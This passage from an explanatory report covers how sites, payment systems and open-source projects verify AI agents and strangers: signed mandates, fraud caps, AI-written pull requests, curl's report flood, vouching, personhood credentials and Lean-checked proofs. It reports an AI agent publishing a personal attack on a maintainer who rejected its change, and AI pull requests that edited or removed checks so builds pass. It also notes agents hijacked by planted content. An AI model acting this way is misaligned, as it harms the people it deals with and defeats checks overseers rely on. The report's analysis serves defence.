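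Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard developed with Google, provides the evidence. According to the FIDO Alliance, it combines the consumer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record.

| Record | What it proves | Who holds the signing key | How authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | A certain company's agent sent the request | The agent's company | The company retires the key or the site blocks it |
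| Access token | The site allowed this agent to act for Dana | The site or its sign-in provider | The token expires or the site cancels it |
| Open mandate | Someone using Dana's key approved these limits | Dana's device | It expires, or Dana cancels it and the issuer checks for that |
| Closed mandate, Dana away | The agent chose this cart and amount | The agent or its company | Dana can stop it only before the payment; afterwards she needs a refund |

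Withdrawing authority works only if the party relying on it finds out. If Dana cancels the mandate at 9:59 but the issuer last checked for cancellations at 9:00, the agent can still buy the tickets. Short expiry times limit this problem because the mandate ends even if no cancellation message arrives.

### What the mandate can't settle

In *Trust by design*, Wee (2026) points out that checking authenticity can't show under whose authority an agent acted. This objection applies fully to signed web requests. Mandates record authority, but they can't show that a purchase was a good one. A misleading listing could persuade the agent to buy seats behind a pillar for $220, and every signature would still be valid. Dana can rule out some bad purchases by naming a seating area, but she can't foresee all of them.

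Someone also has to turn Dana's request into limits. If an agent drafts the mandate from a compacted conversation, the mandate may include an attacker's shop, and Dana may approve it without noticing. Neither Kaushik's post nor the FIDO Alliance's announcement of the work reports any tests against attackers. The compaction experiments suggest that testers should start with this drafting step, because even good cryptography would protect the limits as written, whether or not they were what Dana wanted.

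The signatures help establish what happened, but laws and card-network rules determine who bears the loss. If the agent spends $900 and the issuer accepts the charge despite the $240 limit, the signed record gives Dana strong evidence for a refund. If the agent buys bad seats within the limit, the same record helps the merchant show that she authorized the purchase.

Liability is harder to settle when an agent has been hijacked. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use at $50, but use by someone with the cardholder's actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorized. A merchant could argue that Dana's mandate gave the agent that authority, while Dana could argue that a stranger was controlling it. Until courts or card networks settle the question, a low spending limit is her most reliable protection.

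### Which standards are ready

Merchants and banks can already use some of these methods, but the shared rules for payments by agents are unfinished:

| Work | Organization | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed web requests | IETF | General method published in 2024; working group for bots and agents formed in 2025 |
| Token exchange | IETF | Published in 2020 and available in products |
| Sign-in and delegation for agents | FIDO Alliance | In development since April |
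| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | Google and Mastercard, now at the FIDO Alliance | Contributed as starting points; the alliance's own specifications are in development |
| Card payments by agents | EMVCo | Draft released for comment |
| How personal agents deal with businesses | Meta, Sierra and others | In development |

The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced its two efforts on April 28, but in September Shikiar said the main tasks were still ahead. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, is working on a related framework that would let the parties to a card payment look up what the consumer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

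Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future*, an August post on NIST's blog, that AI agents need a strong identity foundation. The post does not set any requirements.

Merchants will probably have to support several protocols for dealing with agents. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises them not to wait for one protocol to win, because there probably won't be a single winner. Shopify, Stripe and Walmart are among the companies developing one standard with Meta and Sierra, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). Each additional protocol gives merchants another set of rules to check, and a limit that one protocol enforces may be lost when software translates it for another.

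### Who decides which agents may enter

Websites that can reliably identify agents can also exclude them. Bandara and colleagues report that Cloudflare, which carries more than 16% of global internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025 and introduced a system for charging them. They argue that an agent acting for a person should have the same access as that person, and that sites should limit how fast agents send requests instead of banning them.

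One reason for Cloudflare's decision was that in mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler read about 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back to a website. But that figure measures programs that collect pages in bulk, so it is weak evidence about an agent buying two tickets for Dana. A site that blocks both because they are automated turns away a paying customer.

Giving agents the same access as people is too simple a rule, because one person can run far more agents than browser windows. Someone buying tickets could run 1,000 agents when sales open. A ticket site therefore has good reason to limit purchases per person, even if it accepts every company's agents.

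There is a risk that sites will accept only agents from a few large companies. A small developer can sign requests just as securely, but the signature is useless if no site recognizes the key. The companies writing the rules also have a stake in the result. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired the FIDO Alliance's agent sign-in group at its launch, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. Nawrocki notes that donating AP2 helps keep Google deeply involved in this kind of commerce. Sites could reduce the risk by publishing their admission criteria and admitting unfamiliar agents at a slower rate.

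### What delegation records reveal

A full record of Dana's instructions could show where she will be on Friday, how much she is willing to pay and which card she uses. The ticket site doesn't need all of that. If the site had her $240 limit, it might raise the price from $220.

Verifiable Intent lets each party see only part of the record, a technique called selective disclosure. One common way to do this is to hash each detail together with its own random number and sign the list of hashes. Dana's software sends the site the concert, the ticket count, and the random number for each, and the site checks that they match the signed hashes. The card issuer also gets the limit. Without the random numbers, the site could work out the limit by hashing every possible price below $1,000, since there are only 100,000, and comparing the results with the signed hashes.

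Selective disclosure hides details, but not necessarily the links between purchases. If Dana's agent presents the same key to every shop, the shops can compare records and build a profile of her. Using a different key for each shop makes this harder, though the card issuer still sees every payment. The proposal by Bandara and colleagues to name the represented person in web requests would reveal more, because sites would learn the identity of people who were only browsing. Dana's agent can look at prices without saying whom it works for, and identify her only when it buys the tickets.

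## Accepting work and requests from unknown senders

A ticket site can check an agent's signature only if it recognizes the key. Many honest people first approach an organization as strangers, with no key or account on file and no known number to call them back on. They may be offering a fix for a program, reporting a security flaw, listing an apartment or opening an account. A rental site or an open-source project couldn't survive if it turned all strangers away, even though that would be safe.

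### Bounded damage

In May 2026, Zafar and colleagues proposed "bounded-damage architecture" for such cases. If attackers can cheaply pass any identity check, they argue, a platform should put a price on the interaction instead. Everyone pays it, honest or not, and the price rises with the harm the action could do. They describe four mechanisms:

- Escrow: the platform holds a payment until something outside the conversation confirms the deal, such as the handover of keys.
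- Caps: the platform limits how much money or information can change hands in one interaction.
- Slowly earned privileges: a new account can make large transactions only after weeks or months of normal use.
- Delays: a large transfer or an important change takes effect only after a waiting period.

In the rental scam described earlier, escrow would keep Bob's deposit with the platform until he has the keys. The agent posing as Alice has no keys, so it never gets the money, however convincing its messages are. But escrow can't recover a copy of Bob's passport once he has sent it. The platform also needs a way to settle disputes, because a dishonest tenant can take the keys and deny receiving them.

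A delay helps only if someone discovers the fraud before the hold ends. If Bob learns on moving day, ten days after paying, that the apartment was never for rent, a 14-day hold would save his deposit but a three-day hold would not. Zafar and colleagues argue for delays but don't measure how often people use the extra time to uncover a fraud.

Slowly earned privileges look like the weakest of the four. In the same paper, Zafar and colleagues argue that AI agents can build credible account histories faster than any person could. An attacker can't shorten a 90-day wait but can use software to age 1,000 accounts during it.

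### What a cap is worth when identities are cheap

Simple arithmetic shows how much a cap achieves. If a new account can take at most C dollars per transaction, make r transactions a day, and operate for d days before someone discovers the fraud, one identity can take at most

C × r × d

With a cap of $200, two transactions a day and five days until discovery, that is $2,000. An attacker with n identities, each costing k dollars to set up, can make a profit of up to

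n × (C × r × d − k)

If an identity costs $5, each one can net $1,995, and 500 can net $997,500. The cap limits the loss per account, but the platform's total loss grows with the number of accounts. Identities are probably cheap enough to make this practical, since Zafar and colleagues report that sellers offer access to millions of phone numbers for creating fraudulent accounts.

The table shows how different rules would change the result for an attacker with 500 identities:

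| Rule for new accounts | Most one identity can take | Attacker's maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| $200 cap, two transactions a day, discovery after five days | $2,000 | $997,500 |
| Same, with a $50 cap | $500 | $247,500 |
| Same as the first, with discovery after one day | $400 | $197,500 |
| Same as the first, with a $10,000 daily limit for all new accounts together | $2,000 | $47,500 |
| Same as the first, with a $2,500 deposit that fraudsters forfeit | $2,000 | A loss of $252,500 |
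| Escrow until the tenant has the keys | Nothing, unless the attacker fakes the handover | A loss of $2,500 |

The joint limit holds however many identities the attacker has, but the attacker can use up the whole $10,000 every morning and leave honest newcomers unable to do business. A deposit makes the fraud lose money because it exceeds what one identity can take. But it also keeps out honest landlords who can't spare $2,500, and it works only if the platform still holds the money when the fraud is discovered.

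### Open-source projects and AI submissions

In open-source software, the main problem with contributions from strangers is the time they take to review. Anyone can propose a change to a project's code by opening a pull request, which maintainers review and either merge or reject. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* says that contributions have become easier to create but not to review. GitHub, which hosts most of the projects discussed here, now lets maintainers restrict pull requests to existing collaborators or turn them off.

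*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) estimates the extra load on 294 popular projects by comparing their activity in 2025 with a prediction based on data from 2023 and 2024. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than predicted, or about 520 more a week across all of them. For people who contributed to a project only once, the share of pull requests that maintainers merged was 18% lower than predicted. The study has no comparison group of projects untouched by AI, so other changes in 2025 may explain part of the difference.

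In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 projects for pull requests that maintainers had labeled "slop," meaning low-value AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 projects, with two projects accounting for about 42% of them. The count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786, but this is weak evidence about AI-assisted work in general because the sample contains only work they had marked as bad. The true number of unwanted submissions is probably higher, since many projects don't use such labels.

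In 117 of these cases, a maintainer's stated reason was essentially that the work looked AI-made. That judgment can harm honest newcomers. About 4% of the contributors protested, and some said they hadn't used AI.

Most projects don't ban AI outright. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 AI policies and found that 83.3% allow AI in code contributions, usually on conditions such as human review. The most common measures against low-quality AI submissions are closing pull requests quickly, banning users and forbidding fully autonomous agents. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, includes an instruction for such agents to stop and remove the project from their list of targets. This works only if the agent reads and obeys it.

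Other projects use limits that don't depend on recognizing AI. Some cap the number of pull requests. Ghostty, a terminal program, asks that each pull request relate to an issue the project has already accepted, and the web browser project Ladybird no longer accepts any from outsiders, according to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026). AI may not have been the only reason for Ladybird's policy. Asking for agreement first saves reviewers from reading large unwanted changes, but strangers can still flood the project with proposals. Hora and colleagues say it is unclear whether shutting out newcomers is sustainable in the long term.

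### How curl dealt with the flood

The most detailed case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In April 2019, the project began a bug bounty, which rewarded people for reporting security flaws. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, partly because of AI-written reports. If each report takes two hours to check, the time needed to find one real vulnerability rises from about 13 hours to at least 40.

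Curl stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January, as *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced. Reports dropped substantially at first, but the project had also moved to a different reporting site, so ending the rewards may not explain the whole drop. Curl also considered charging a small fee per report but rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would have created more work, and the fee would have kept out some people with real findings.

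Then the reports became much better and even more numerous. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, described "a high volume high quality flood" produced mainly with AI. Stenberg, who founded curl, was soon handling more than one report a day, about double the rate in 2025. Filtering out AI-written reports would now have removed many of the useful ones. The maintainers were short of time because each plausible report needed investigation and each real flaw needed a fix.

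In July the curl maintainers took a break from vulnerability reports and told researchers to hold them all until August 3 (*curl summer of bliss*, 2026). Stenberg (2026) later wrote that the maintainers felt relief within days and returned to work they had neglected. No emergency occurred, and support for paying customers continued. He didn't yet know whether attackers had gained from the pause but said he would be surprised if they had.

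Reports continued after the break. In October, curl released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, including one rated "high," only the third with that rating since 2021. A researcher at Anthropic had found it in September with the company's new scanner, which presumably uses AI. If the flaw had been reported at the start of July, the report would have waited a month.

Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers more time to exploit them before a fix is out, but the project accepts that risk to cope with the volume of reports.

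### Vouching

A project can also accept work from strangers if someone it trusts vouches for them. In February 2026, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that can automatically close pull requests from people nobody has vouched for. Projects can also block people by "denouncing" them, and combine their lists so that someone trusted by one project doesn't have to earn that trust again at another, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*.

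Vouching limits how many identities an attacker can use if each member can vouch for only a few people. If 20 members can each admit five newcomers a year, at most 100 get in. But if newcomers can also vouch, one bad account can admit five more, which can admit 25, which can admit 125. The project should let only established members vouch and record who admitted whom, so that when one account turns out to be bad, it can review all the accounts linked to it.

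Shared lists save honest contributors time, but they spread mistakes. Suppose a project accepts anyone trusted by at least one of 50 other projects, and each of those projects has an independent 2% chance of wrongly trusting a particular attacker. The attacker then has a 64% chance of getting in (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The project could reduce this risk by requiring two endorsements or by giving people from other lists fewer rights at first.

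Requiring endorsements disadvantages people who don't know anyone in the project. In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners reported in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, 39% said they were likely to require endorsements or verified identities, compared with 73% for stricter automated checks.

### Proving that an account belongs to one person

A site can ask for proof that each account belongs to a different person, instead of relying on someone who knows the newcomer. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta describes the personhood credentials that she and other researchers proposed in 2024. An issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them one credential. The holder can then show a website that the credential is valid without revealing who they are. Each site sees a different pseudonym, so sites can't link a person's accounts by comparing records.

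In one common design, the person's device keeps a secret number and computes

pseudonym = SHA-256(secret ‖ website)

A person's pseudonym differs from site to site but stays the same within each site, so a ban lasts even if they open a new account. The device also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the secret belongs to a valid credential without revealing the secret or which credential it is.

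Issuers can check people in several ways. World, formerly Worldcoin, converts an iris scan into a code and compares it with those of earlier users. Other issuers check a passport or driver's license, and BrightID analyzes who has vouched for whom. A credential's reliability depends on that check. In leaked audio from 2025, the founder of another issuer, Humanity Protocol, admitted that it had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million IDs as human.

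Zafar and colleagues accept that the 2024 proposal takes privacy seriously but raise three objections that they think better engineering can't remove.

One concern is centralization. Critics argue that guaranteeing nobody has two credentials anywhere would require a single registry, or several that share enough data to spot duplicates, which could reveal who people are. But the 2024 proposal only limits each person to one credential per issuer. If a site accepts five issuers, one person can open five accounts. That is too many for a vote, but for a rental site it is much better than 500. DiResta also favors several issuers over a single global registry, partly so that no company or government controls who counts as a person.

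Exclusion is harder to avoid, because some people can't provide a usable fingerprint or iris scan and others object on religious grounds. If a system wrongly rejects 1% of 50 million people, it shuts out 500,000. DiResta notes that authentication failures in India's Aadhaar identity system have reportedly kept eligible people from getting food rations. She proposes offering several ways to qualify, including having trusted people confirm someone's status, and a practical way to recover a lost credential. Each alternative gives attackers another route to try, but that seems better than cutting people off from essential services.

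The last objection is surveillance. Zero-knowledge proofs limit what each website learns, but a government or company could later change the system to collect more. DiResta shares this concern and points out that the US Social Security card once said it wasn't for identification, yet the number became a general identifier. She wants banks and health services to be able to require strong credentials while much of the internet remains open to people without any. The public seems to make a similar distinction. In a survey she helped conduct, more than 75% of respondents said they would use such credentials for financial or medical services, but only about 25% said they would for social media.

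People can also rent out their credentials. DiResta expects a market in such "mule" accounts, but argues that no system can eliminate fraud, so the goal should be reasonable friction in the right places. By the earlier arithmetic, friction is enough when renting a credential costs more than an attacker can take with it. If renting costs $50 and each identity can take $2,000, attackers will pay. If a new account can take only $20 a day and the site discovers fraud within two days, each identity brings in at most $40 and the attacker loses money. The credential therefore works best with a tight cap on what a new account can take.

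A personhood credential also doesn't identify the person responsible for an account. Early in 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the charting software matplotlib. After the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him personally. The agent's operator was hard to trace. A credential would have let the project ban the operator and any agents using the same credential, but it wouldn't have revealed who the operator was. For this reason, DiResta also wants a record of which person an agent acts for. Like the signed delegations described earlier, such records remove some of the anonymity that personhood credentials are meant to protect.

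### Work that a machine can check

For some work, the recipient doesn't need to know anything about the sender. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. This one was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean community confirmed that it was correct.

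In Lean, a theorem consists of a statement and a proof, as in this one-line example:

`theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

A proof of "2 + 2 = 4" can be the single word "rfl," which makes Lean confirm that both sides evaluate to the same number. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof by checking it against the rules of logic, regardless of whether a famous mathematician, an anonymous stranger or an AI wrote it.

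The checker doesn't know what the author meant to prove, however. Someone could rename the example "riemann_hypothesis," and Lean would still accept it as a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. An author could also add the hypothesis itself as an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof, and then "prove" it in one line. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore lists four requirements:

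1. The statement of the hypothesis must be right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code must compile. Dozens of people confirmed this on their own computers.
3. The code must prove that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Several independent checkers must accept the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check the full proof. People had to examine a short statement, and computers checked the rest.

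Proof checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models helped find several in 2026, in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. The community responded by encouraging more independent checkers, because a false proof is unlikely to exploit the same bug in all of them. There are now 36. Breitner also built a checker with a formal proof of its correctness. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a checker bug without being told to.

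Few other kinds of work come with a complete, exact statement of what counts as correct. A project's automated tests can show that a code change gives the right answers in the cases they cover, but not that it is safe in all other cases or that anyone needs it. In the sample that Raskin and colleagues studied, maintainers cited a failed build only 42 times. More often they saw no value in the change (92 times) or could not make sense of it (122 times), and no test would have settled those questions.

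The sender also must not be able to alter the test. Raskin and colleagues found pull requests that edited or removed a project's automated checks to make the build pass. A project should therefore run its own copy of the checks. It should run them in a sandbox, because testing a stranger's code means running it.

Maintainers can only partly verify a security report by running code. A reporter can include a short program that triggers the flaw, and the maintainers can run it to see whether the problem is real. But in many of the AI-generated reports that the curl project receives, the program combines options in ways that no real application is likely to use. The program may crash as reported, but a maintainer still has to decide whether the crash puts anyone at risk.
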